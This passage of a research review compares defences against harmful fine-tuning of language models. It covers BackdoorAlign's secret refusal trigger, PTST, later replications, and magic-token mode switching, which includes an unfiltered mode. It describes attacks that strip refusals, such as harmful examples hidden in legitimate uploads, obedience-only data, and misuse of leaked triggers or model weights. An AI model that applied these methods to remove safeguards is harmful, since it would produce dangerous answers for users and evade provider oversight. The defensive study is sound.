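| GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful fine-tuning | BackdoorAlign | 1.73 | 14.91% |

On Llama 2, BackdoorAlign brought the attack success rate (ASR) down to 3.64%, almost its original level. Attacks succeeded on 10 of the 275 questions, compared with 9 for the original model. GPT-3.5 Turbo remained less safe than it was originally, with 41 successful attacks compared with 15, but adding the prefix lowered its ASR far more than the safety examples alone did.

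The ASR here is the share of answers that contain none of about 30 refusal phrases, so it cannot be compared with the figures from Lyu and colleagues.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two measures in the table cannot both be right about how many answers were refusals. Without a defence, 24.36% of the answers contained a refusal phrase. If all of those had been real refusals with a score of 1, and every other answer had scored 5, the average would have been

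$$0.7564 \times 5 + 0.2436 \times 1 \approx 4.03.$$

The actual average was 4.86, so many answers that counted as refusals must have been harmful. The same calculation for plain safety examples gives a ceiling of 3.40, but the actual score was 4.55, so the fall in ASR from 75.64% to 60.00% overstates how much they helped on this model. The discrepancy is much smaller for BackdoorAlign, which has a ceiling of 1.60 and scored 1.73. GPT-4's ratings support the main result on both models, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo the gap between the two defences appears wider by these ratings than by the keyword count.

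### Harmless requests

The provider adds the prefix to every conversation, and the training data pairs it only with refusals. A model could fit that data perfectly by refusing anything that follows the prefix. Wang and colleagues used three general tests to check whether the model had become less useful in this way. ARC-Challenge has difficult multiple-choice science questions, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. In MT-Bench, the model answers open-ended questions on writing, coding and other tasks, and GPT-3.5 marks the answers out of 10.

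| Model | Defence | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, before fine-tuning | None | 51.19% | 45.81% | 7.16 |
| Llama 2, harmful fine-tuning | None | 51.11% | 44.32% | 6.02 |
| Llama 2, harmful fine-tuning | Plain safety examples | 50.68% | 45.30% | 6.32 |
| Llama 2, harmful fine-tuning | BackdoorAlign | 51.88% | 45.21% | 6.25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, before fine-tuning | None | 82.49% | 67.87% | 8.56 |
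| GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful fine-tuning | None | 69.77% | 66.18% | 8.38 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful fine-tuning | Plain safety examples | 70.88% | 66.51% | 8.22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful fine-tuning | BackdoorAlign | 69.17% | 66.37% | 8.46 |

Harmful fine-tuning caused nearly all of the decline. Models with BackdoorAlign did about as well as undefended models after the same attack. Without any defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more than 12 points on ARC-Challenge, and Llama 2 lost more than a point on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues attribute these losses to forgetting.

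Wang and colleagues attribute this result to what the models had learned before fine-tuning. A chat model already answers harmless questions normally and refuses harmful ones, so eleven examples are enough to attach its existing refusals to a new cue. To start refusing harmless questions, the model would have to unlearn a great deal, which so few examples are unlikely to cause.

The argument is plausible, and the benchmark scores show that the model does not refuse everything after the prefix. They are weaker evidence about how often it refuses innocent questions, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Wang and colleagues did not measure these refusals separately.

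### The choice of prefix

Wang and colleagues wanted a prefix that would leave the meaning of the conversation unchanged and that users could not guess. A customer who guessed that the prefix was "You are a helpful assistant" could put the same words before harmful examples in the uploaded data and so train away the link between the prefix and safe answers. Random tokens have no meaning that could interfere with the task and are very hard to guess.

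When Wang and colleagues put the prefix before the inputs of the Llama 2 model trained on plain safety examples, its ASR barely fell, from 34.91% to 33.09%. The protection must therefore come from training with the prefix, not from the random tokens themselves. A BackdoorAlign model becomes considerably less safe when the prefix is missing.

Wang and colleagues also tried two meaningful texts as the prefix with Llama 2. They used the safety prompt that Meta recommended for the model and a request of about 150 tokens, written by GPT-4, for helpful and harmless answers. The ASR was 7.64% with Meta's text and 7.27% with GPT-4's, compared with 3.64% for random tokens. ARC-Challenge scores were almost identical. The researchers suggest that the model recognises random tokens more easily as a trigger because they are so unlike ordinary text.

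That explanation is based on a difference of about 10 questions out of 275. Wang and colleagues did not report error bars, because repeating the fine-tuning would have cost too much, so chance may account for part of the difference. The meaningful prefixes also did far better than plain safety examples. Secrecy is the stronger reason to prefer random tokens, since Meta's safety prompt is public.

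Wang and colleagues also tested prefix lengths of 10, 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 tokens, with five different random strings at each length. The average ASR fell as the prefix grew and levelled off at about 150 tokens. They chose that length because a longer prefix would add computation to every request without much further benefit.

Shorter triggers worked in later experiments. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, studied several helpful uses of triggers and called BackdoorAlign the most direct precedent for their work. They trained Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 2 models of 7 to 13 billion parameters to respond safely to harmful prompts when the system prompt contained a special marker. The default training set had 200 examples with the marker and 200 without. All four models then gave the intended response to every harmful test prompt that included the marker. Increasing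 the marker's length from 5 to 30 tokens made little difference in most cases.

The two findings on length do not necessarily conflict. The experiments in *Backdoor4Good* did not include a customer who uploads harmful examples, so the marker did not have to compete with training that favoured compliance. A longer and stranger prefix may help most against such training. The newer results also show that tying safe answers to a trigger works on models other than the two from 2023 that Wang and colleagues used.

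### The choice and number of safety examples

With so few safety examples, the choice of questions matters. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them, each with 11 questions, the same prefix and Llama 2:

| Source of the 11 questions | ASR | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| One reserved question from each category | 3.64% | 51.88% |
| Random choice from the reserved questions | 7.64% | 50.85% |
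| A language model, one question per category | 20.73% | 50.51% |

Wang and colleagues generated the questions in the last row with a copy of Llama 2 whose refusals they had already removed by harmful fine-tuning, because the original model would have refused to write them. They gave it a sample question from each category.

These questions covered every category, but the ASR was more than five times as high as with reserved questions that also covered every category, so coverage alone cannot explain the best result. The reserved questions had the same authors and style as the test questions, which probably helped. The generated questions may also have been worse examples. Because a provider cannot know in advance how attackers will phrase their requests, 20.73% may be a more realistic estimate of the ASR with 11 examples. It was still well below the 34.91% for plain safety examples, even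 though those used the reserved questions.

Lyu and colleagues had found that plain safety examples protected Llama 2 less well against harmful requests that began like maths problems than against direct ones. Wang and colleagues did not test BackdoorAlign on requests in an unfamiliar format, so it is unclear whether the prefix makes a model refuse harmful requests in general or mainly those that resemble the safety examples.

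Another way to protect the model is to add many more plain safety examples. With 100 of them, the ASR was 33.09%, hardly better than with 11. It fell to 9.82% with 200 and 4.73% with 300. BackdoorAlign reached 3.64% with 11 examples, so Wang and colleagues calculate that getting a similar result with plain examples takes more than 27 times as much safety data.

This saving may matter less to a large provider than the ratio suggests, because the provider could write 300 refusals once and reuse them for every customer. However, those refusals would outnumber the 100 examples in the customer's upload and make each training run longer. The figures also depend on the size of the attack. A customer who uploaded 1,000 harmful examples might force the provider to add many more plain refusals, though Wang and colleagues did not measure this for either defence.

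BackdoorAlign also worked with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones fixed. Llama 2's ASR was 95.27% without a defence, 40.36% with plain safety examples and 2.91% with BackdoorAlign. ARC-Challenge accuracy fell from 51.19% in the original model to 45.82% without a defence, 48.21% with plain safety examples and 46.84% with BackdoorAlign. The undefended model scored lowest, so here too the harmful fine-tuning seems to have caused most of the loss.

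### Harmful examples among ordinary data

A customer who wants a useful model that also gives harmful answers would upload mostly ordinary data. Wang and colleagues simulated this by training Llama 2 on two tasks. The first was summarising dialogues from SAMSum, a collection of about 16,000 conversations written by linguists. The second was turning plain English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For each task, they added the same 100 harmful examples to 1,000 ordinary ones.

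They measured task performance on 200 examples with Rouge-1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. The original model scored 0.26 on summaries and 0.16 on SQL, with an ASR of 3.27%. After fine-tuning, the results were:

| Training data | Defence | Summary score | ASR, summary model | SQL score | ASR, SQL model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | None | 0.48 | 6.55% | 0.95 | 8.73% |
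| Ordinary only | BackdoorAlign | 0.45 | 0.73% | 0.92 | 0.73% |
| Ordinary and harmful | None | 0.48 | 72.00% | 0.95 | 55.64% |
| Ordinary and harmful | Plain safety examples | 0.47 | 22.55% | 0.92 | 14.55% |
| Ordinary and harmful | BackdoorAlign | 0.46 | 10.55% | 0.91 | 6.91% |

The harmful examples did not reduce performance on either task. A customer could therefore hide them in a legitimate dataset and get a model that performs its task well and also answers harmful requests.

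BackdoorAlign lowered the ASR in both cases and reduced task performance only slightly, by 0.02 to 0.04 points. Its advantage over plain safety examples was smaller than with a fully harmful upload. The two defences differed by less than 8 percentage points in the SQL test, compared with 31 in the first experiment. The summary model with BackdoorAlign had a higher ASR than the model trained on ordinary summaries with no defence.

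The defence was most effective when the upload contained nothing harmful. In each task, only 2 of the 275 answers counted as harmful, fewer than for the original model. This matters for honest customers because ordinary data can also weaken refusals. The result also shows that the model can learn the association without harmful examples. Such examples may still sharpen it, as Wang and colleagues proposed, but these experiments cannot show this because the same examples also push the model towards compliance.

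The 11 safety examples made up about a tenth of the training data in the first experiment and about a hundredth in the mixed tests. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that how well a model learns a harmful trigger depends mainly on how many examples contain it and very little on their share of the data. In its fine-tuning experiments, this held as the ordinary data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. If triggers for refusal work the same way, a provider would not need many more safety examples for a very large upload. The mixed tests only partly support this, since the ASR under BackdoorAlign was somewhat higher than with the smaller dataset.

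Wang and colleagues also tested the "Absolutely Obedient Agent" attack, which uses no harmful examples, with 100 conversations made from Alpaca data. Fine-tuning on these raised Llama 2's ASR to 89.45% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's to 48.72%. With BackdoorAlign, the rates were 0.36% and 4.7%, both slightly below those of the original models. ARC-Challenge accuracy was lower with the defence than without it, by 1.4 points for Llama 2 and 3 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo. BackdoorAlign does not depend on recognising harmful uploads, which is a practical advantage because content filters failed to flag this kind of data in the 2023 study.

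### What BackdoorAlign and PTST each rely on

At inference, BackdoorAlign and Pure Tuning, Safe Testing (PTST) both precede the user's message with text that was not in the customer's or owner's training data. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore never teaches the model to comply when that text is present.

PTST and BackdoorAlign differ in why the added text makes the model safer. PTST relies on the meaning of its safety prompt, which is a plain-language instruction to be safe. The model has already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so PTST can work without any safety examples in the fine-tuning data. BackdoorAlign's random tokens contain no instruction, and they had almost no effect on a model that had not trained with them. The model has to learn from the safety examples to associate this particular string with refusals.

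That association still relies on the original safety training. Wang and colleagues say 11 examples are enough because the model can already recognise and refuse harmful questions. The examples connect this ability to a new cue, so both defences reactivate existing behaviour rather than teach refusal from scratch.

The test that used Meta's safety prompt as the trigger combined the two ideas. The prompt was absent from the customer's data, as in PTST, but appeared in the safety examples. The resulting ASR of 7.64% could come from the prompt's meaning, the learned association or both. Separating the two would require using the safety prompt at inference on a model given the same harmful fine-tuning but no safety examples, and Wang and colleagues did not report such a test.

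The difference also affects who can use each defence. PTST suits an owner who controls the training prompt and doesn't want to undermine the model. A hostile customer could copy a public safety prompt into the uploaded data and pair it with harmful answers, which would remove the mismatch that PTST relies on. With a secret prefix, the customer doesn't know what to copy, but the provider has to supply safety examples, keep the prefix secret and add it to every conversation.

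### Costs and limits

The 11 safety examples add little training time. On one A100, a graphics processor common in AI research at the time, an epoch for Llama 2 took an average of 18.77 seconds with them and 16.40 without. Over time, the defence probably adds more computation at inference, since the model has to process 150 additional tokens in every conversation.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method still requires some safety examples and a little more training. They also leave open whether it would work earlier, when developers first turn a pre-trained model into a safe assistant through instruction training or human feedback. Such a model would not yet have learned to refuse harmful requests, so the prefix would have no existing refusal behaviour to bring out, and 11 examples might be far too few.

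Another problem is that the trigger could weaken if a customer fine-tunes the same model again. BackdoorAlign trains on the customer's data and the safety examples together, whereas *Backdoor4Good* first trained the triggers into models and then fine-tuned them on other data. The triggers often still worked after training on Dolly's general instructions, but training on computer code could weaken them. In some models the safety trigger was more fragile than triggers for other behaviour. A provider that allows repeated fine-tuning would probably have to add the safety examples, with the same prefix, to every round.

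## How the two defences did in tests by other groups

Three later papers tested one or both defences, mostly on newer models. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested PTST and BackdoorAlign side by side. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested only BackdoorAlign, as did *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also measured the effect of harmful data on Llama 3.1. All seven people who wrote *Safety at One Shot* also worked on that paper, so the three papers come from two research groups.

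Both groups were proposing rival defences. They chose the settings for PTST and BackdoorAlign as well as for their own methods, and they had less reason to tune the older methods carefully, so their figures may understate how well PTST and BackdoorAlign can work. This is less of a problem when comparing PTST with BackdoorAlign, because Yi and colleagues had no stake in either.

Yi and colleagues trained each model with LoRA for ten epochs on 1,000 examples, of which 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% were harmful. They gave BackdoorAlign 100 safety examples, compared with 11 in its original experiments. They then used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers to 1,000 harmful prompts. The two 2026 papers used the HarmBench classifier and the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues.

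Each of the last two columns gives three figures, in the order no defence / PTST / BackdoorAlign. A dash means the researchers did not report that figure. The rows from Yi and colleagues average the results across the five harmful shares, and the rows for Llama 3.1 and for Qwen trained only on harmful data show results after five epochs.

| Paper | Model | Training task | Harmful share | Judge | Harmful answers (%) | Task score (%) |
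|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | Sentiment | 5–25% | Llama Guard | 49.4 / 11.7 / 15.2 | 94.3 / 93.4 / 93.6 |
| Yi and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | News topics | 5–25% | Llama Guard | 42.0 / 14.6 / 8.4 | 86.7 / 83.1 / 86.5 |
| Yi and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | School maths | 5–25% | Llama Guard | 33.2 / 6.8 / 11.7 | 60.0 / 57.4 / 60.2 |
| Yi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Sentiment | 5–25% | Llama Guard | 53.1 / 16.3 / 6.0 | 94.7 / 94.0 / 94.7 |
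| Yi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Sentiment | 5–25% | Llama Guard | 45.5 / 9.8 / 42.1 | 95.3 / 95.0 / 94.8 |
| *Safety at One Shot* | Llama 2 7B | Database queries | 0% | HarmBench | 15.4 / – / 6.9 | 99.4 / – / 91.5 |
| *Safety at One Shot* | GPT-4.1 | Database queries | 0% | HarmBench | 12.4 / – / 3.9 | 100.0 / – / 98.4 |
| *Understanding and Preserving Safety* | Llama 3.1 8B | School maths | About 1% | HarmBench | 97.4 / – / 19.5 | 84.9 / – / 81.0 |
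| *Understanding and Preserving Safety* | Llama 3.1 8B | None | 100% | HarmBench | 95.5 / – / 10.0 | – |
| *Understanding and Preserving Safety* | Qwen2.5 7B | None | 100% | HarmBench | 98.8 / – / 13.1 | – |

### PTST with harmful training data

Lyu and colleagues designed PTST for owners whose data is harmless. It still helped when some of the data was harmful, but the protection weakened as the harmful share grew. In the sentiment test on Gemma 3, Yi and colleagues found that PTST cut the rate of harmful answers from 34.9% to 3.7% when 5% of the training data was harmful, and from 53.8% to 19.7% when 25% was harmful.

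Without a defence, the share of harmful answers had already reached 51.0% when 10% of the data was harmful, and it barely rose after that. Under PTST it kept rising, from 7.3% to 19.7%, because the additional harmful examples continued to weaken the model's refusals under the safety prompt. PTST has no safety examples to counter this effect.

Lyu and colleagues compared PTST with a model that had the safety prompt in both training and testing, but Yi and colleagues did not. Their results therefore do not show that leaving the prompt out of training helped. The prompt might have reduced harmful answers in their test even if it had also been present during training.

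PTST also lowered task accuracy in every row, by under one point for sentiment, 2.6 points for maths and 3.7 points for news topics. Lyu and colleagues had found a similar loss on maths with Llama 2.

### BackdoorAlign on newer models

Neither defence was consistently safer. Averaged over the three models in the sentiment test, 12.6% of answers were harmful with PTST and 21.1% with BackdoorAlign, but Qwen accounts for the whole difference. Gemma and Llama alone averaged 14.0% with PTST and 10.6% with BackdoorAlign. On Gemma, BackdoorAlign did better when the task was news topics, and PTST did better when it was sentiment or maths.

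BackdoorAlign did oddly poorly on Qwen, reducing harmful answers only from 45.5% to 42.1%, while plain safety examples without a trigger reduced them to 30.3%. BackdoorAlign worked much better on the same version of Qwen in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where harmful answers fell from 98.8% to 13.1% even though all the customer's data was harmful. The model can therefore link a trigger to refusals.

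The defence may have failed because of how Yi and colleagues implemented it. They describe adding the trigger to the user's prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues put it before the system prompt. If the trigger appeared in one position during training and another at inference, the model might not have responded to it. The two groups also used different training data and learning rates, so the cause is uncertain.

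BackdoorAlign, like PTST, weakened as the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data grew. On Gemma, 5.0% of answers were harmful at the smallest share and 22.5% at the largest. Wang and colleagues had suggested that harmful examples might strengthen the defence. If they did here, the benefit was too small to offset the extra training to comply with harmful requests.

Longer training also weakened BackdoorAlign. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful examples and measured the attack success rate (ASR) after 5, 10 and 20 epochs. With BackdoorAlign, Llama 3.1's ASR rose from 10.0% to 15.4% and then 46.3%. After 20 epochs, Qwen's ASR was 37.6% and Mistral's was 43.2%. All three models had an ASR of 100% at that point without a defence, so the trigger still prevented more than half of the attacks. With plain safety examples instead of BackdoorAlign, Llama's ASR was 25.4%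 after 5 epochs and 64.7% after 20.

The results after fine-tuning on harmless data were worse than the original ones. Wang and colleagues had found that Llama 2 with BackdoorAlign had a lower ASR after fine-tuning on database queries than before. In *Safety at One Shot*, the same model answered none of the harmful requests before fine-tuning on such queries, but 6.9% afterwards with BackdoorAlign. For Llama 3.1, Zhang and colleagues measured an increase from 1.5% to 12.6% after five epochs on database queries and to 28.9% after twenty. Both rates are well below the 28.5% and 45.0% measured without a defence.

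Different amounts of ordinary training may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 database queries, whereas the dataset that Zhang and colleagues describe has tens of thousands. More training on ordinary data could weaken the link between the trigger and refusals, as extra epochs did. The judging methods also differ, since Wang and colleagues counted refusal phrases.

Small differences between results in *Understanding and Preserving Safety* deserve little weight, because its tables give two different rates, 27.0% and 21.8%, for what appears to be the same undefended Qwen model after five epochs on database queries. The drop from nearly 100% to between 10% and 16% on harmful data is far too large to be explained by such an inconsistency.

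### The dispute over lost performance

*Safety at One Shot* reports that hidden triggers protect the model but worsen its performance on general tasks. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, BackdoorAlign lowered Llama 2's database score from 99.4% to 91.5%. Its accuracy on MMLU, the test of academic subjects, fell from 45.78% to 43.19%, and its MT-Bench score for open-ended answers fell from 7.15 to 6.82. GPT-4.1 lost 1.6 points on the database task, 2.1 on MMLU and 0.32 on MT-Bench.

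Wang and colleagues found no further loss of general performance from BackdoorAlign, but they compared it with a model that harmful fine-tuning had already weakened. *Safety at One Shot* compares BackdoorAlign with a model that had lost almost no general performance after fine-tuning on harmless database queries.

In the mixed-data experiments by Wang and colleagues, Llama 2 scored 53.07% on ARC-Challenge, the science test, after fine-tuning on ordinary database queries alone. With 100 harmful examples and BackdoorAlign added, it scored 52.13%. For the summarising task, the corresponding scores were 53.33% and 52.73%. Both drops were less than one point, and the harmful examples probably caused part of them. Safety examples without the trigger gave almost identical scores of 52.13% and 52.65%, so the trigger itself seems to have lowered the scores little, if at all.

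The two papers agree that BackdoorAlign can reduce performance on the customer's task. Wang and colleagues also saw a small drop on database queries, from 0.95 to 0.92 on harmless data. The papers disagree about how much performance on the customer's task falls and how the defence affects general ability. The choice of model cannot explain the disagreement, because both tested Llama 2.

The number of safety examples is a more likely explanation. *Safety at One Shot* does not give the number it used for BackdoorAlign or describe the trigger, but reports that the defence added 0.21 GPU hours to the training of Llama 2. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety*, BackdoorAlign used 500 safety examples and added 0.23 hours to the training of a slightly larger model. If *Safety at One Shot* also used hundreds, its model was trained to refuse on far more examples than the original 11. *Safety at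 One Shot* also found, with its own repair method, that task performance fell noticeably as the number of safety examples grew.

The weight of those examples may matter too. Wang and colleagues added up the loss over all the training data, so each safety example counted as much as each customer example. Zhang and colleagues instead describe BackdoorAlign as minimising

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{safety}}\!\left[-\log p(a \mid t \Vert s, u; \theta)\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{customer}}\!\left[-\log p(a \mid s, u; \theta)\right],$$

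where $t$ is the trigger, each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over one set of examples and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. In the original method, $\alpha$ is simply the safety examples' share of the data, at most about 0.10. A larger $\alpha$ gives the refusals more influence and the customer's task less, which could lower task scores in a way that the original version would not.

*Understanding and Preserving Safety* contains the strongest evidence that the trigger itself lowers a model's general performance. After training on maths problems and harmful examples, Llama 3.1 scored 69.2% on MMLU without a defence, 65.1% with 1,000 plain safety examples, and 60.2% with BackdoorAlign. BackdoorAlign scored lower than the plain examples despite using half as many safety examples, so the number of examples cannot explain the difference. The weighting or another setting might explain it, since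 the experiment changed more than the trigger.

Yi and colleagues' results favour Wang and colleagues, at least on task accuracy. Across the three tasks on Gemma, average accuracy was 80.3% without a defence, 80.1% with BackdoorAlign and 78.0% with PTST. Yi and colleagues used 100 safety examples, enough to reduce harmful answers substantially on that model. However, they did not run general tests such as MMLU, where Zhang and colleagues found the largest loss.

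*Safety at One Shot* and the original BackdoorAlign paper both report an MT-Bench score of exactly 7.16 for Llama 2 before fine-tuning, although GPT-4 marked the answers in one and GPT-3.5 in the other. Two judges could arrive at the same average by chance, but this is unlikely enough to cast some doubt on where the baseline came from. The reported loss under BackdoorAlign does not depend on this baseline, since it is measured against the fine-tuned model.

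Training on a few safety examples with a trigger appears to do little harm to general ability, while training on hundreds may lower it by several points. A fair test would train the same model twice on the same safety examples with the same weighting, once with the trigger and once without, and run both versions on general benchmarks. Wang and colleagues did this with 11 examples and found almost no difference. Neither of the two 2026 papers made this comparison with a larger number of examples.

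### What the outside tests leave open

Researchers have reported that harmful fine-tuning has succeeded on commercial services. *Safety at One Shot* reports this for GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's own service. Those results don't show how well PTST or BackdoorAlign would work there against harmful uploads. Among these three papers, the only outside test of either defence on a closed model used harmless database queries.

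None of the three papers tested PTST on purely harmless data, and none reports reproducing BackdoorAlign with the original 11 safety examples and 150 random tokens. Zhang and colleagues ran several jailbreak attacks, but only against the original models, undefended fine-tuned models and models trained with their own method. The limited original tests of PTST are therefore still the only evidence of how either older defence handles requests worded to get around refusals.

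The papers also do not report how often the trigger makes a model refuse harmless requests that only sound dangerous, and Wang and colleagues did not measure this either. The open-weight models in these tests have at most eight billion parameters, and no group without a competing method has yet compared the two defences on a larger one.

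## Later trigger designs: tokens that select a mode and a trigger absorbed into the weights

BackdoorAlign relies on one secret string that the provider adds to every conversation. Of two later designs, magic-token co-training uses several secret strings, each of which selects a different way of answering, so the operator can control more through the prompt. The other, Safety Guidance Trigger (SGT), uses a trigger only during training and builds its effect into the model's parameters, so nobody has to add anything to the prompt afterwards.

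### Three answers to every prompt

Si, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, trained one model to answer in three modes. In positive mode it gives lawful, helpful answers and steers harmful requests towards something constructive. In negative mode it answers without safety limits, and in rejective mode it declines. The operator selects a mode by putting a "magic token" in the system prompt, which in their examples is a string of eight random letters and digits.

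The researchers intended the positive mode for the public. The unfiltered mode is for red-teaming, in which a company attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. The refusing mode is for requests that a separate filter has flagged as risky.

They started from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had it write its own training data. For each prompt, the model received a written safety policy and produced all three answers at once. The resulting data covered 10,977 English prompts, under a policy based on American norms, and 16,521 Chinese prompts, under a list of risks from a Chinese regulation. The rest of the data was ordinary conversations.

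The training itself is ordinary fine-tuning. Write $t_k$ for the string that belongs to mode $k$, and $a_i^{(k)}$ for the answer to message $u_i$ in that mode. Training on the safety data minimises

$$-\sum_i \;\sum_{k \in \{\text{pos},\,\text{neg},\,\text{rej}\}} \log p(a_i^{(k)} \mid t_k, u_i; \theta).$$

Every message appears with three incompatible answers, and only the string determines which one the model should give. Every safety prompt here provides this contrast, whereas in BackdoorAlign it arises only if the customer uploads harmful examples.

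### Safety scores and the separation of the modes

An in-house classifier scored each answer 0 if it was harmful, 1 if it was a refusal and 2 if it was safe and constructive. The final score is the average as a percentage of the maximum, so a model that refused everything would score 50. The researchers checked 2,540 of the classifier's labels by hand and found 97.5% of them correct.

The table gives averages over five English and four Chinese test sets, which include jailbreaks. The last three rows are for one model trained on both languages. Each of the three rows above them combines results from an English model and a Chinese model.

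| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before this training | 78.29 | 73.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model | 87.45 | 80.27 |
| Trained on the positive answers only | 93.03 | 89.13 |
| Positive answers, then preference training | 97.58 | 92.80 |
| Magic tokens, positive mode | 97.55 | 95.03 |
| Magic tokens, both languages, positive mode | 97.45 | 95.13 |
| Same model, no system prompt | 93.97 | 91.51 |
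| Same model, random string | 90.83 | 88.27 |

Most of the English gain came from the quality of the positive answers, since training on those alone raised the score by almost 15 points. Writing all three answers together seems to have improved the positive ones. When Qwen3-8B wrote only positive answers, training on them gave a score of 77.55, slightly below the original model's. Adding the other two modes and the strings raised the score by another 4.5 points, about as much as a second stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers.

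Si and colleagues also judged whether each answer was safe by a majority vote of three public classifiers. On a set of English jailbreaks, the share of safe answers rose from 57.6% for Qwen3-8B to 92.5% in positive mode, so the improvement doesn't depend on the in-house classifier.

To see how cleanly the modes separate, the researchers classified the English model's answers in each mode:

| Mode selected | Safe and constructive | Harmful | Refusal |
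|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 95.8% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Negative (unfiltered) | 31.8% | 67.8% | 0.4% |
| Rejective | 11.4% | 0.0% | 88.6% |

The positive mode rarely produced harmful answers, although the rate reached 3% on jailbreaks. The unfiltered mode was the least consistent. Si and colleagues attribute this partly to XSTest, a test set with 200 harmful questions and 250 harmless ones that only sound dangerous. They say the model sensibly gave safe answers to many of the harmless questions.

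Their XSTest figures also show that both modes handle many harmless questions badly. In unfiltered mode, half of the 450 answers were harmful, or about 225. The model gave harmful answers to 71% of the 200 harmful questions, or 142, so about 83 harmful answers came from harmless questions. In rejective mode it refused 84% of all questions, or about 378. Even if it refused all 200 harmful ones, it must also have refused around 70% of the harmless ones. That may be acceptable if the operator selects this mode only after a filter has flagged a request, but the filter would then have to be accurate.

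The researchers also looked for the separation inside the model. They took the scores it assigned to every possible first token of an answer and grouped them by how the classifier had labelled the full answer. For each answer $i$, let $d_{\text{own}}(i)$ be its average distance from the other answers in its group and $d_{\text{other}}(i)$ its average distance from the nearest other group. They averaged

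$$\frac{d_{\text{other}}(i)-d_{\text{own}}(i)}{\max\{d_{\text{own}}(i),\,d_{\text{other}}(i)\}}$$

over all answers and called the result the Safety Alignment Margin. It can range from −1 to 1, and higher values mean tighter and more distinct groups. The new model reached 0.131 and Qwen3-8B 0.033.

Si and colleagues treat the margin as evidence of robustness, but the measurement doesn't support that conclusion. They calculated the new model's value from answers in all three modes, but used only normal answers for the other models. Refusals also tend to open with the same few words, so a model that often refuses on command will produce a distinct group of first tokens. A value of 0.131 is also low on this scale.

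### An unsafe mode in the weights

The drawback of this design is that it deliberately trains the model to give harmful answers in its unfiltered mode, whereas ordinary safety training tries to suppress them. Anyone who can put the right string in the system prompt can then get those answers. The greater danger with magic tokens is therefore that an outsider obtains the string, while in BackdoorAlign the model becomes less safe if its secret string is missing.

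The operator's server adds the string, and users never see it. Si and colleagues also tested the model with a wrong string and with no string, and it remained safer than Qwen3-8B in both cases. Their score implies that at most 9.2% of its English answers were harmful with a random string, and at most 6.0% with no system prompt. The positive answers have evidently become close to the model's default. The model did worse with a random string than with none, perhaps because it sometimes responded as if the string had selected one of the other modes.

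Neither test resembles an attack by someone who has the string or is searching for it. Guessing eight random letters and digits through a chat window is impractical because there are about 2.8 trillion combinations. But someone with the weights could search the model directly for any input that produces the unfiltered answers, or fine-tune it to give them by default. The researchers did not report whether the modes survive further fine-tuning.

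They kept this model private because of its unfiltered mode and published a version without that mode, TinyR1-Safety-8B. The published version has a new "adhere" mode for general use, which puts helpfulness first. On average across six test sets, the public classifiers rated 96.7% of its answers safe in positive mode and 62.4% in adhere mode. Adhere mode scored lower than the original Qwen3-8B on all six. Removing the deliberately harmful mode therefore did not make it safe to let users choose among the remaining modes.

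Three of the same four researchers later criticised the design for applying one mode to every subject. *Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot, which should discuss drugs but refuse to help with weapons. Their newer system, PACT, classifies each request before answering it. A global policy trained into the parameters covers critical risks such as terrorism and child exploitation, for which the model may only refuse or redirect the user. For other risks, the operator writes a policy in the prompt and can tell the model to comply.

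The model learns to follow the global policy only from examples, although the researchers call the policy non-overridable. They tested requests that triggered the global policy even though the operator's policy allowed them. The model's answers were safe 99.4% of the time on their own test set and 83.3% on a public one, CoSApien. The second figure probably comes from very few requests, since only around 7% of the queries triggered the global policy, but it still shows that a learned rule can fail when the prompt contradicts it.

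### Control tokens in pretraining

Researchers used tokens to choose a model's behaviour before these systems existed. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues put a "good" or "bad" token before each segment of a small model's pretraining text. Text generated after the "good" token had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for text from a model pretrained in the ordinary way.

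*Safety Pretraining* (2025) applied a related method to a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A special tag marked unsafe passages in the pretraining data, and at inference the system discarded the half of its candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. The developers also rewrote harmful pages and added examples of refusals. After later safety training, this model and an ordinary one both answered almost no harmful requests. Fine-tuning both on grade-school maths then raised the attack success rate sharply in the ordinary model and much less in the safety-pretrained one. Early training may therefore help refusals survive harmless fine-tuning, although the rewritten pages and refusal examples, rather than the tag, could explain much of the difference.

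Like any system prompt, a control token has the weakness of sitting in the same stream of text as everything else the model reads. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a problem of inference. A model that has to work out from the text what kind of document it is continuing can change its estimate after a few misleading sentences, which gives whoever writes them control over the estimate.

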